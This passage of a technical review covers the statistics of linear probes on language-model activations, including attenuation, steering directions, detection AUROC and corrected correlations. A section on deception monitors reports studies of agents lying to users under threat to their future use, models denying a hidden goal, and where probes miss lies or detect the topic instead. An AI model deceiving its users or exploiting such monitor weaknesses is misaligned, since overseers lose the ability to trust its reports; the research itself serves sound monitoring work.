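Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, also model the activation given the concept, but let it follow a curve. They gave three language models of 6 to 8 billion parameters two-digit additions and multiplications, and read the activation at the final equals sign. For each of 108 concepts, such as an operand, a carry or the last digit of the answer, they first found the directions in which the average activation depends on the concept value. Within those directions, they modelled the coordinates c for a concept value v as

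c = Wᵀφ(v) + ε

The function φ maps each value v to a point on a shape. For a circle with a period of 10, φ(v) is (cos 2πv/10, sin 2πv/10), which places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around the circle, with 9 next to 0. The matrix W rotates and stretches the shape, and the variance of the normal noise ε can depend on v.

Kumar and colleagues compared shapes by their marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed coordinates averaged over all the W that the prior allows. The marginal likelihood penalises complicated shapes because they spread their probability over more possible patterns. They accepted a shape only if its marginal likelihood was at least about 150 times that of a baseline, a cubic curve.

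In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus won. A straight line was also a candidate but did not come first in any of the 1,457 fits, which is evidence against h = az + e as a description of numbers.

A linear probe can have large errors even when the activations contain no noise, because they may lie on a curve. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle, with no noise. The best linear prediction of the digit explains only 63% of its variance, and it gives 3.5 for a 0 and 5.5 for a 9. Treating 0.63 as the reliability and dividing each prediction's distance from the mean of 4.5 by it changes these to 2.9 and 6.1, which are still far from the true values. The errors depend on the digit, so they aren't classical, and no rescaling can remove them.

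Kumar and colleagues then checked whether each shape belongs to its concept or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit might be reading the product 21 instead. They removed the directions of related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. The advantage of the shape over the baseline grew in only 19% of 1,330 cases. They call the shapes in those cases "owned" and the other 81% "inherited".

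Finally, Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along certain directions with its average and measured the model's accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.6 percentage points when they did this for all the probe's directions, and by 7.7 points when they did it for the shape's directions alone. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test. This count is conservative because each case had to clear four thresholds, but it suggests that a successful probe is weak evidence about what a model computes. Kumar and colleagues don't use their shape model to score individual cases or to correct attenuation.

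### Reading with the weights, intervening along the encoding direction

The reversed regression estimates the encoding direction a, while an ordinary probe gives the weights w. The two vectors generally point in different directions, even with unlimited data.

Marks and Tegmark illustrate why logistic regression can fail to return the truth direction. In their example, truth moves the activations along one direction, and a feature unrelated to truth moves them along a second direction that is not orthogonal to the first. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the second feature to reduce that feature's interference.

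For example, suppose truth raises only the first of two entries, so a = (1, 0), while topic raises both equally. Truth and topic each have variance 1, and each entry has independent noise of variance 0.25. The best weights are then proportional to (1, −0.8), which cancels most of the topic's effect. The reliability of the score is 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the projection onto a.

In this model, one should use w to read truth from the activation but a to change it. Adding a raises truth by 1 and leaves topic unchanged, whereas adding (1, −0.8), which lies along w, is equivalent to raising truth by 1.8 and lowering topic by 0.8.

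*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) draws the same distinction for brain recordings. It contrasts a surgeon, who has to know where a function originates before removing tissue, with a brain–computer interface, which only has to read the signal.

We can get a from w with the least-squares equation. Since Var(h)w = cov(h, z) = σ_z²a,

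a ∝ Var(h)w

In the example, Var(h) has the rows (2.25, 1) and (1, 1.25). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.45, 0), which points along a. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on brain recordings, gives this formula with the warning that the result is hard to trust when the classifier performs poorly. The formula is also inexact for ridge regression, where Var(h)w equals σ_z²a − kw. If labels are available, subtracting the class averages is simpler.

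The experiments are mostly consistent with this. Marks and Tegmark report that the difference of class averages classifies about as well as other probes and has a larger causal effect on the model's output. Emneby and colleagues found that ridge probes steered better than least-squares probes, perhaps partly because the weights turn toward a as the ridge penalty grows.

But too large a penalty made their results worse again, so a itself was apparently not the best direction. This may be because swapping activations uses the same direction to read the new value and to write it, so a direction between w and a may work best.

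### Probe coefficients and the effects of interventions

Even the right encoding direction shows only how activations vary with the concept across texts, not how the network responds to a change in those activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how much the two can differ.

Guo and colleagues worked with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from thousands. Researchers often find features that correlate with a behaviour, then add or remove them to change that behaviour. The team studied four language models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each feature, they regressed the log-probability of the correct answer on the feature's score at the last token, and used the slope to predict the effect of adding the feature. They compared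 this slope with the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change, and with the measured effect of adding a little of the feature.

The slopes were far too large. For features with the largest slopes, the median effect of a small step was only 0.25% to 0.76% of the slope, depending on the model. The gradient matched the effect almost exactly. When Guo and colleagues removed features instead, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, and the slope in 17–35%. (They counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the slope often predicts zero for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens.)

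They prove that the gap between the slope and the gradient is the sum of three terms:

- **Curvature:** The slope across different texts differs from the network's average sensitivity to small changes.
- **Omitted variables:** Other parts of the activation move together with the feature in the data but not in the intervention.
- **Uneven edits:** The size of the change varies between texts along with the network's sensitivity. This matters for removing a feature, but is zero when one adds the same amount everywhere.

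They illustrate the second term with an activation that has two identical entries, (x, x), in a network that uses only the second. A probe on the first entry has a slope of 1, but changing that entry doesn't affect the network's output. Moving along a = (1, 1) corrects this because it changes both entries together, as they change in the data. It doesn't correct the curvature term, which was about as large as the slope.

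Attenuation correction would increase the error, since these slopes are already more than a hundred times too large as predictions of a small intervention. A corrected slope can describe the data accurately and still predict the effects of steering very poorly. The gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, so there is little reason to rely on the slope for interventions. However, at five times a feature's largest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features.

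### Hewitt's objection to linear directions

The model h = az + e assumes that a concept has one direction, and that the activation moves further along it when more of the concept is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against relying on either assumption.

He reports two experiments with steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its output. In the first, he trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four tasks, depending only on the vector's length. One task was writing responses with negative sentiment. If length measured the intensity of a concept, a longer vector should produce more of the same behaviour. In the second, he trained two vectors that each steer toward one task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

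These vectors could be called artificial, because gradient descent found them for exactly this purpose and ordinary text may never move activations that way. Hewitt doesn't think averages of activations or sparse-autoencoder features are more natural, and notes that trained vectors steer better. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and artificial vectors to define it formally. He also accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear.

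I would separate two uses of the model here.

The objection matters more for intervening than for reading. To read a concept, h = az + e only has to describe the activations that actual texts produce, and Hewitt's trained vectors give little evidence about those. But his experiments show that adding 2a needn't have twice the effect of adding a, though the model suggests it would, so one has to test an intervention at the strength one plans to use.

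One can partly check whether the model describes actual texts by testing whether the concept follows a straight line. This test requires labels with at least three levels, such as low, medium and high confidence, because any two class averages lie on a line. If the middle average is clearly off the line between the other two, the noise formulas will misstate the reliability, as they do for digits on a circle.

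One can also estimate a separately on several data sets and compare the directions. Marks and Tegmark found that statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated true from false along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Pooling the two sets in the smaller model would largely cancel the estimate of a. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*

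(2025) likewise reports that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour, and that it works better on data sets whose positive and negative activations are further apart.

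## What correction changes in detection

Dividing every score by the same positive number, such as the reliability, doesn't change their order, so it can't change the AUROC. Correction can improve detection only if it does something more, such as changing the probe's weights relative to one another or removing some of the noise.

### Rescaling moves only the threshold

To use a probe as a detector, one picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases flagged. The table gives both rates for the earlier two-entry example, where z is ±1 and ρ is 0.5.

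| | Shrunken score | Unshrunk score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Threshold for 1% false positives | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| True-positive rate at that threshold | 37% | 37% |
| False-positive rate with a threshold of 0.66 | 1% | 4.8% |

The last row shows what happens if someone rescales the scores but forgets the threshold.

With normal noise that is equal in both classes, detection depends only on s, the distance between the class averages in standard deviations of the noise:

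AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

true-positive rate at 1% false positives = Φ(s − 2.33)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example, s is 2 for both scores because rescaling doubles the gap and the noise.

*Calibration* is a practical example of this. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that rescaling cut the probe's calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.024 to 0.009 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The probe's AUROC was 0.809, and rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not change it.

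A good AUROC also doesn't show that a probe's scores measure how strongly a property is present. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on six models separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a peak AUROC above 0.70. But across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe scores and a judge's graded scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer.

### New weights

Changing the weights relative to one another can change how the probe ranks the cases. In the earlier example with truth and topic, the best weights give an AUROC of 0.98, while projecting onto the encoding direction gives 0.90 because the projection doesn't cancel the topic. Hai and Li derive general formulas for this situation, and on synthetic data their probes came within 0.005 of the predicted AUROC for the best weights.

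Least squares finds the best direction if there is enough data and the noise is normal and equal in both classes. Hai and Li prove that no classifier has a higher AUROC than least squares under these conditions. Errors-in-variables weights can therefore only match or lower the AUROC on equally noisy data. They also give worse predictions on such data.

Corrected weights can improve detection if the activations are less noisy after fitting than they were during it. Suppose an activation has two entries, each equal to the truth label (±1) plus noise. Stable differences between statements add a variance of 1 to each entry, and differences in wording add another 3 to the first. Least squares weights the entries in the ratio 0.25 to 1. Subtracting the wording variance before fitting makes the weights equal. The table compares the AUROCs of the two sets of weights when the user averages the activations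 over several wordings of each statement, which reduces the wording noise.

| Wordings per statement | Least-squares weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.897 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Very many | 0.957 | 0.977 |

With four wordings the two are about equal. This assumes we know the noise covariance exactly.

### Whitening

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested another way to get new weights: whitening, which transforms the activations so that all entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With enough data, this makes no difference to ordinary least squares, because the fitted weights can undo the transformation. But it affects probes with a penalty on large weights. Without whitening, the penalty favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight there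 is enough to change the score. If those directions carry an irrelevant feature that usually accompanies the label, the probe will tend to rely on it.

Holstege and colleagues fitted penalised logistic probes to the last layer of image networks and of BERT, a text model. In one data set, Waterbirds, the type of bird in a photograph usually matches the background. They measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest. Whitening raised this worst-group accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points over ten runs, compared with no preprocessing. It also helped on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender.

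In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related, and negation words are the misleading cue. Whitening made no significant difference on this dataset. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not lie along high-variance directions, and that a probe may need it for the task. Combining whitening with existing methods for avoiding misleading cues sometimes helped on Waterbirds, but in one case on MultiNLI it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points.

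Whitening isn't a noise correction, because it uses the total covariance of the activations and no estimate of the noise. Its connection to the least-squares probe is closer than it looks, though. For balanced labels and more entries than examples, Holstege and colleagues show that the widest-margin classifier on fully whitened data has the weights

w = Σ̂_h⁺ Xᵀy / (n − 1)

where Σ̂_h⁺ is a generalised inverse of the activations' sample covariance. This is the least-squares formula. So the result on Waterbirds suggests that a logistic probe can gain from moving toward the least-squares weights, and says little about correcting those weights for noise. (Whitening also makes it easier for a probe to use low-variance directions. These may help detection, but in the experiments by Emneby and colleagues they were useless for steering.)

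### Cases with different amounts of noise

So far, every case has had the same noise variance. Suppose instead that half the statements come from clean text, where the unshrunk score has a noise variance of 1, and half come from messy text, where the noise variance is 4. Ranking all the statements by the unshrunk score gives an AUROC of 0.828.

The log-odds equal twice the unshrunk score divided by its noise variance, so an unshrunk score of 2 gives log-odds of 4 for clean text and only 1 for messy text. Ranking the statements by log-odds raises the AUROC to 0.855.

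For detection, noisier scores should shrink more. Dividing each score by its own reliability, rather than by one common value, would remove this difference and lower the AUROC. The unshrunk scores are still right for comparing group averages, so the same project may need both kinds.

The gain depends on knowing which cases are noisier. One could use paraphrases to estimate the noise variance for each type of text, but two or three paraphrases of a single statement would give a very noisy estimate for that statement.

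### Averaging over variants

Averaging the scores of several variants of an item reduces noise directly. If the noise is independent across k variants, its variance falls to 1/k of the original and s grows by a factor of √k. With four variants, s in the example rises from 2 to 4, which raises the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.998 and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 37% to 95%.

Averaging over k variants doesn't reduce the noise they all share. If a fraction r of the noise variance is common to all variants, the average has a noise variance of r + (1 − r)/k times the original.

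| Share of noise common to all variants | AUROC, 4 variants | AUROC, unlimited variants | True positives at 1% false positives, 4 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.998 | 1.000 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.963 | 0.977 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.929 | 0.932 | 40% |

Paraphrases of a statement share its topic, so the lower rows are probably more realistic for a truth probe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, wording accounted for about 5% of the variance of answers in the directions that separate correct from incorrect ones. The wording changes were mild, such as adding "Simply put" before the answer, and averaging over them would probably help little.

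At the other extreme, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* found AUROCs around 0.55 on paraphrased questions. Reaching the example's 0.921 from there would take about 127 paraphrases with independent noise, so a probe that bad on paraphrases needs different training data.

Combining a good score with other readings can also make it worse. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) combined a probe with a second score to detect errors in the boxes that models draw around objects. The combination raised AUROC by 0.049 to 0.063 for boxes around the wrong object, but slightly worsened detection of boxes that only partly covered the right object.

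The two scores correlated at about 0.35 among these partial errors. After the researchers subtracted the part of the second score that the probe could predict, the remainder detected partial errors with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.53, so it added mostly noise. If the noise in two scores correlates at 0.35, an equal-weight average beats the first score only if the second has at least 64% of its signal-to-noise ratio.

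*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested detectors that have no access to activations and look for made-up answers by comparing several responses to the same question. Increasing the number of responses from 3 to 20 had no consistent effect on AUROC.

Subtraction can remove shared noise that averaging leaves in place. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after a model's response. They score the activations with the reply "Yes." and again with "No.", then take the difference to remove bias specific to the context.

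This might work because subtracting one score from the other cancels their shared noise. If the two scores are z + c + u₁ and −z + c + u₂, where c is the shared noise, half their difference is z + (u₁ − u₂)/2. If half the noise in the example is shared, this gives an AUROC of 0.998 from two readings, while averaging ordinary variants cannot exceed 0.977. But the method requires the concept's contribution to change sign between the replies while the shared noise stays the same.

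A third option is to remove wording noise from the activations. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) describes a method that reduced paraphrase variation in Gemma-2-9B by a factor of 3.6 to 5.0, depending on the style of paraphrase. Cutting the noise variance by a factor of four would help as much as averaging four independent variants, provided the method doesn't also remove part of the concept.

### When the noise changes after fitting

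A change in the noise can affect the threshold, the ranking, or both. Suppose a detector uses unshrunk scores and the threshold of 1.33 from the first table. If a new prompt template adds 0.5 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.921, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. If the noise variance instead quadruples, the AUROC falls to 0.760 and the false-positive rate rises to 12%.

A fresh sample of negative cases is enough to find a new threshold, but restoring the ranking is harder. If the extra noise affects some entries more than others, new weights from the earlier formula with Σ_old and Σ_new can partly restore it. If all the noise grows by the same factor, the best direction stays the same, so only averaging or cleaner inputs will help.

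Template changes may often be of the first kind. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) embedded the names of image categories in 400 caption templates, such as "an image of" followed by the name, using models that represent images and text together. The noise from changing templates was almost completely correlated across coordinates. The paper argues that replacing one fixed phrase with another should shift all inputs consistently. Such a shift is harmless to the AUROC if all cases use the same template, but it becomes noise if the template varies between cases.

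Changing a prompt can also damage the ranking. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that switching to a minimal prompt format lowered the AUROC of standard probes by an average of 11.1 points across six trivia data sets. The AUROC of probes transferred from another model and recalibrated changed by only about 1 point. The paper suggests that the strongest probes may rely on features specific to one model and prompt style. In the typing-error study by David and colleagues, by contrast, the AUROC hardly changed, while the detection rate at a fixed threshold fell by 12 points.

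### Texts that carry no signal

A low AUROC may also mean that many of the texts don't express the concept. Hai and Li define purity, α, as the share of texts that do. In their experiments, marked sentences mention a group, while neutral ones use words like "person" and have random labels.

To find the highest possible AUROC, pick one case from each class at random:

- With probability α², both are marked, and the best probe orders them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2).
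- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one is marked. If neutral texts lie halfway between the two classes, the gap is s/2, so the probability of a correct order is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- With probability (1 − α)², neither is marked, and the order is a coin flip.

Adding these up gives

maximum AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

In the two-entry example, a purity of 0.3 lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.647. Even without noise, the AUROC at that purity would be only 0.755. The same limit applies to nonlinear probes and to any correction for attenuation, because a neutral sentence contains no signal to recover.

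Hai and Li tested the formula on the same six models and four attributes, using penalised logistic probes on the middle layer. When splitting the data, they kept sentences built from the same context together. With only marked sentences, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000, although s ranged from about 8 to 40. With 300 sentences and a purity of 0.3, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, while the formula predicted 0.754 or 0.755. They attribute the gap to limited training data, since the formula describes the best possible probe.

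They also tested nine levels of purity, predicting each curve with the value of s from the marked sentences. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048. This is decent evidence for the formula but a weaker test of the noise model, because when s is this large, the prediction depends almost entirely on α, which the researchers set themselves.

With 150 test cases in each class, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.033 around 0.5. Cross-validation increases this standard deviation, so Hai and Li multiply it by 1.4. An AUROC then has to exceed about 0.58 to count as better than chance at the 5% level. If it falls below that, they recommend calling the test underpowered rather than the model unbiased.

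They also ran cross-validation five times on the same data with different random splits. Treating the five results as independent would have produced false positives 22–37% of the time instead of 5%. Anyone comparing AUROCs before and after a correction has the same problem, since repeated splits of one data set can't substitute for new data.

### High AUROC, few detections

Most of the text a deception monitor checks is honest, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a million honest responses would trigger 10,000 false alarms. The monitor's usefulness therefore depends on its true-positive rate at a strict threshold, which can be low even when the AUROC is high.

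In 2025, Apollo Research trained logistic-regression probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them in more realistic situations where Llama-3.3-70B deceives. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 for this work. Apollo also found that the probe fired far less on chat unrelated to deception, which suggested that it partly detects deception as a topic. If so, a threshold set on ordinary chat will produce more false alarms on honest text about deception.

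*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a high AUROC with poor detection. The researchers had AI agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and other apps under pressure, such as a notice threatening the agent's future use. A language model judged whether the agent's reports to the user matched its actions. The researchers then ran transcripts from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic probes on its activations. They scored each transcript by its highest token score.

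The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts. The next table compares its true-positive rates with those the normal model predicts for the same AUROC.

| False-positive rate | True positives, observed | True positives, normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% |

Most deceptive transcripts seem to score just below the highest-scoring honest text, within a narrow range, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes how many are detected. Dividing all the scores by ρ wouldn't help, but reducing the noise might, especially since each transcript is scored by its highest token score, so noise in any token of a long transcript can cause a false alarm.

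These rates are rough. The 18.9% is 7 of 37 transcripts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues count false positives per turn but true positives per transcript. An honest transcript has many turns, so its chance of triggering at least one alarm could be higher than 1%. If the AUROC of 0.979 uses the same transcript scores, that chance can be at most 2.6%. The probe reads a different model from the one that wrote the reports, so these results may not carry over to a model monitoring its own activations.

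Other probes do better at strict thresholds. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, only one of which is lying. Their largest probe caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate. Given the probe's AUROC of 0.995, the normal model predicts 96% at that rate. This probe is a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, so the result doesn't show what a linear probe could do.

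### Detection before and after correction

No published study seems to have fitted a probe that explicitly models activation noise, such as an errors-in-variables probe, to a language model and compared detection with and without the correction. The effects of correction in the examples above come from algebra, not from measurements on probes.

Kumar ran the closest test, but changed the training data rather than the estimator. He instructed Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained logistic probes on the last token of each response. He then added training responses in four styles, including pirate and poetic, and tested the probes on four other styles, including Shakespearean and sarcastic. The average AUROC on the test styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.921 to 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Sarcasm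 was the hardest style in both, with an AUROC of 0.932 in the larger model even with the added training styles.

Training on varied styles adds style noise to Var(h), so the probe learns to give less weight to entries that style affects. The formula with Σ_old and Σ_new is meant to do the same without new labels. Kumar's results are therefore indirect evidence that weights suited to the new noise can improve detection. But the new training set was also larger, which may explain some of the gain.

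Kumar also reports that styles reduced the average AUROC of a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.485, and attributes the recovery to the more varied training data. That probe used layer 27, while the later comparison used layer 34, where the probe without style training already reached 0.921 on the new styles. So most of the recovery came with the change of layer.

It is also unclear what these probes detect. The models sometimes gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for these cases and 1.000 for actual lies, so the probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie.

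## Correcting group differences and correlations

Researchers often use a probe to test whether a prompt, a persona or a stage of training changed a concept inside a model. They treat the probe score as the outcome and report a difference between group averages or a correlation with another measure. Noise shrinks both, but rescaling the scores corrects only some versions of these results.

### How far each score moves

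Suppose a new prompt raises z by δ in every case and leaves the noise unchanged. The shrunken score averages ρz at a given z, so its average rises by ρδ. The unshrunk score averages z, so its average rises by δ.

Many studies standardise the scores instead, dividing them by their standard deviation so that their variance is 1. The shrunken score has variance ρσ_z², and therefore a standard deviation of √ρ·σ_z. The standardised score rises by

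ρδ / (√ρ·σ_z) = √ρ·δ/σ_z

Starting from the unshrunk score, whose standard deviation is σ_z/√ρ, gives the same answer. Here are the results for ρ = 0.64, σ_z = 1 and δ = 0.5.

| Score | Rise in the average | Standard deviation within a condition | Rise divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unshrunk | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| Standardised | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
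| Noise-free z | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The standard deviation used to standardise a group difference has to come from within a condition. Combining two equally large conditions before standardising adds the gap between their means to the spread. A gap of 0.40 within-condition standard deviations shrinks only to 0.39, but a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.66.

### Cohen's d

The last column of the table is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Rescaling a score multiplies both by the same number, so all three probe scores have the same d. Dividing the scores by ρ therefore corrects the raw difference but not d.

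Noise lowers d by widening the groups. On the unshrunk scale, the noise-free standard deviation is σ_z and the observed one is σ_z/√ρ, so

noise-free d = observed d / √ρ

With a reliability of 0.64, a d of 0.40 becomes 0.40/0.8 = 0.50.

The ρ in this formula is the reliability within the groups being compared, which may be much lower than in the training data. Suppose the probe comes from the example above, but z has a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group of the new study. The noise variance is still 0.5625, so the reliability within groups is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5625) = 0.31. A shift of 0.5 in z is now a full standard deviation, but the observed d is 0.55. Dividing by √0.31 recovers the correct value of 1, while using the training reliability of 0.64 gives 0.69. (The shrunken score still moves by 0.32, because its weights haven't changed.)

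Correction multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the p-value stays the same and the effect is no easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a d of 0.50 at the 5% level, a study needs about 63 cases per group if the scores are free of noise, and about 98 if their reliability is 0.64. Only less noisy scores can reduce that number.

Many probe experiments run the same items under both conditions and divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Correcting this version of d requires the reliability of the changes, which can be very different from that of the scores. If a prompt raises z by exactly δ in every item, all the variation in the changes is noise, so their reliability is zero and no finite noise-free d exists. The average change in the unshrunk score is a better measure to report.

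### Correlations

The argument for correlations is similar. Independent noise in two measures leaves their covariance alone but inflates both standard deviations, by 1/√ρ_x and 1/√ρ_y. This gives Spearman's correction:

noise-free r = observed r / √(ρ_x·ρ_y)

For example, if a probe score with reliability 0.64 correlates at 0.30 with a human rating whose reliability is 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.30/(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.42. If the other measure, such as a model's parameter count, has no noise, its reliability is 1 and the corrected correlation is 0.30/0.8 = 0.375.

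The formula fails if the two measures share noise, as two probes on the same activation usually do. Suppose two concepts are unrelated, the reliabilities are again 0.64 and 0.81, and the noise in the two scores correlates at 0.5. The shared noise alone makes the scores correlate at 0.5 × √(0.36 × 0.19) = 0.13, and the correction raises this to 0.18, although the true correlation is zero.

### Uncertain reliabilities and correlations above 1

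If we know the reliability exactly, we can divide both ends of a confidence interval by the same number as the estimate. If we only have an estimate of it, its error adds to the uncertainty. For Cohen's d, the relative standard errors combine approximately as

(SE of corrected d / corrected d)² = (SE of d / d)² + (SE of ρ / 2ρ)²

For correlations, there is one such extra term for each estimated reliability.

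Suppose the reliability is estimated at 0.64 with a standard error of 0.08. With 100 cases per group, the 95% interval for the corrected d of 0.50 runs from 0.14 to 0.86, barely wider than the 0.15 to 0.85 it would be if the reliability were known exactly. With 2,000 cases per group, it runs from 0.40 to 0.60, compared with 0.42 to 0.58 for a known reliability. Even with unlimited cases, the interval would run from 0.44 to 0.56, and only a more precise reliability estimate could narrow it.

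The correction is much less certain when reliability is low. If ρ is 0.20 with the same standard error, its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36, so an observed d of exactly 0.40 could correspond to anything from 0.67 to 2.0. The approximation above is poor here, and it is safer to resample the items many times and repeat the whole calculation, including the reliability estimate, on each resample.

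A corrected correlation can also exceed 1, which a real correlation cannot. It does so when the observed value is larger than √(ρ_x·ρ_y), which is 0.72 in the earlier example. If the noise-free correlation is 0.9, the expected observed value is 0.65, but with 50 cases there is about an 18% chance that it exceeds 0.72. Underestimated reliabilities and shared noise have the same effect. Resetting the result to 1 hides a useful warning, so one should report the uncorrected value too.

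A related mistake is to divide a correlation by the test-retest correlation instead of its square root. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that compare a simulated person's accuracy with how well the real person reproduces their own answers two weeks later. In one, simulations of 1,000 people were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. For correlations, this kind of ratio over-corrects. If people's answers correlate at 0.64 between the two occasions, a simulation that predicted everyone's stable views perfectly would correlate with one occasion at √0.64 = 0.80. Dividing that by 0.64 would give it a score of 1.25 instead of 1.

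### Measuring topics in company reports

In some studies, the scores are not on a scale where these formulas apply directly. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested whether activations can be used to measure how much a text concerns environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters. For each topic, they used 2,000 financial sentences that experts had labeled yes or no.

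Their linear probe fits a ridge classifier at each layer and combines the scores by logistic regression. They compare it with "concept vectors", which score a sentence by the average cosine similarity between its activations and a few directions. For display, they rescale the concept-vector scores to run from −1 to 1, using the lowest and highest score in each data set, but their classification thresholds use the raw scores. They don't correct any score for noise.

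Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores is a poor basis for comparing groups, because the range grows with sample size. Normally distributed scores span about 4.5 standard deviations in a sample of 50 and about 6.1 in a sample of 500. A shift of one standard deviation would appear as 0.44 in the smaller sample and 0.33 in the larger one.

Hazenoot and colleagues also built ten-sentence paragraphs with a known number of sentences on the topic, then computed rank correlations, which depend only on order, between that number and the scores. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for the probe on activations averaged over tokens, and from 0.41 to 0.83 for the average of five concept vectors.

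The number of sentences contains no error, so treating these as ordinary correlations and squaring them gives rough reliabilities of 0.67 to 0.86 for the probe and 0.17 to 0.69 for the concept vectors. These are probably too high for real reports, where the amount of ESG content may vary less between paragraphs. The test also doesn't show whether going from two sentences to four raises the score as much as going from six to eight, and the sentence labels are only yes or no, so neither validates the size of a difference in scores.

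### Correlations that noise makes too large

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Hsu, Chou and Chen used probes and also applied Spearman's correction, but only to the human data. In their study, 272 Taiwanese university students answered seven psychological questionnaires with 16 subscales. The researchers gave a language model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict that student's answers to the other six.

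They then correlated the subscales across the simulated students and regressed these correlations on those among real students. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates how strongly the traits correlate. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 1.53, with the highest in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Some exaggeration is expected, because noise in the students' answers weakens the human correlations and a model need not reproduce that noise. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment, using 816 people's answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire to predict nine other scales. They attribute the exaggeration to this kind of noise filtering. According to Hsu and colleagues, the slopes in that experiment were close to 1 after correction.

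To test this explanation, Hsu and colleagues divided each human correlation by √(α_x·α_y) and reset values beyond ±1 to ±1. Here α is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly a scale's questions vary together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total)

where k is the number of questions. They left the models' correlations alone, on the grounds that a simulated person has no equivalent of human measurement error. The table shows the corrected slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

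| Human measures included | Pairs of measures | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 |
| 12 subscales with α of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 |
| 9 subscales with α of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 |
| 5 subscales with α of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 |

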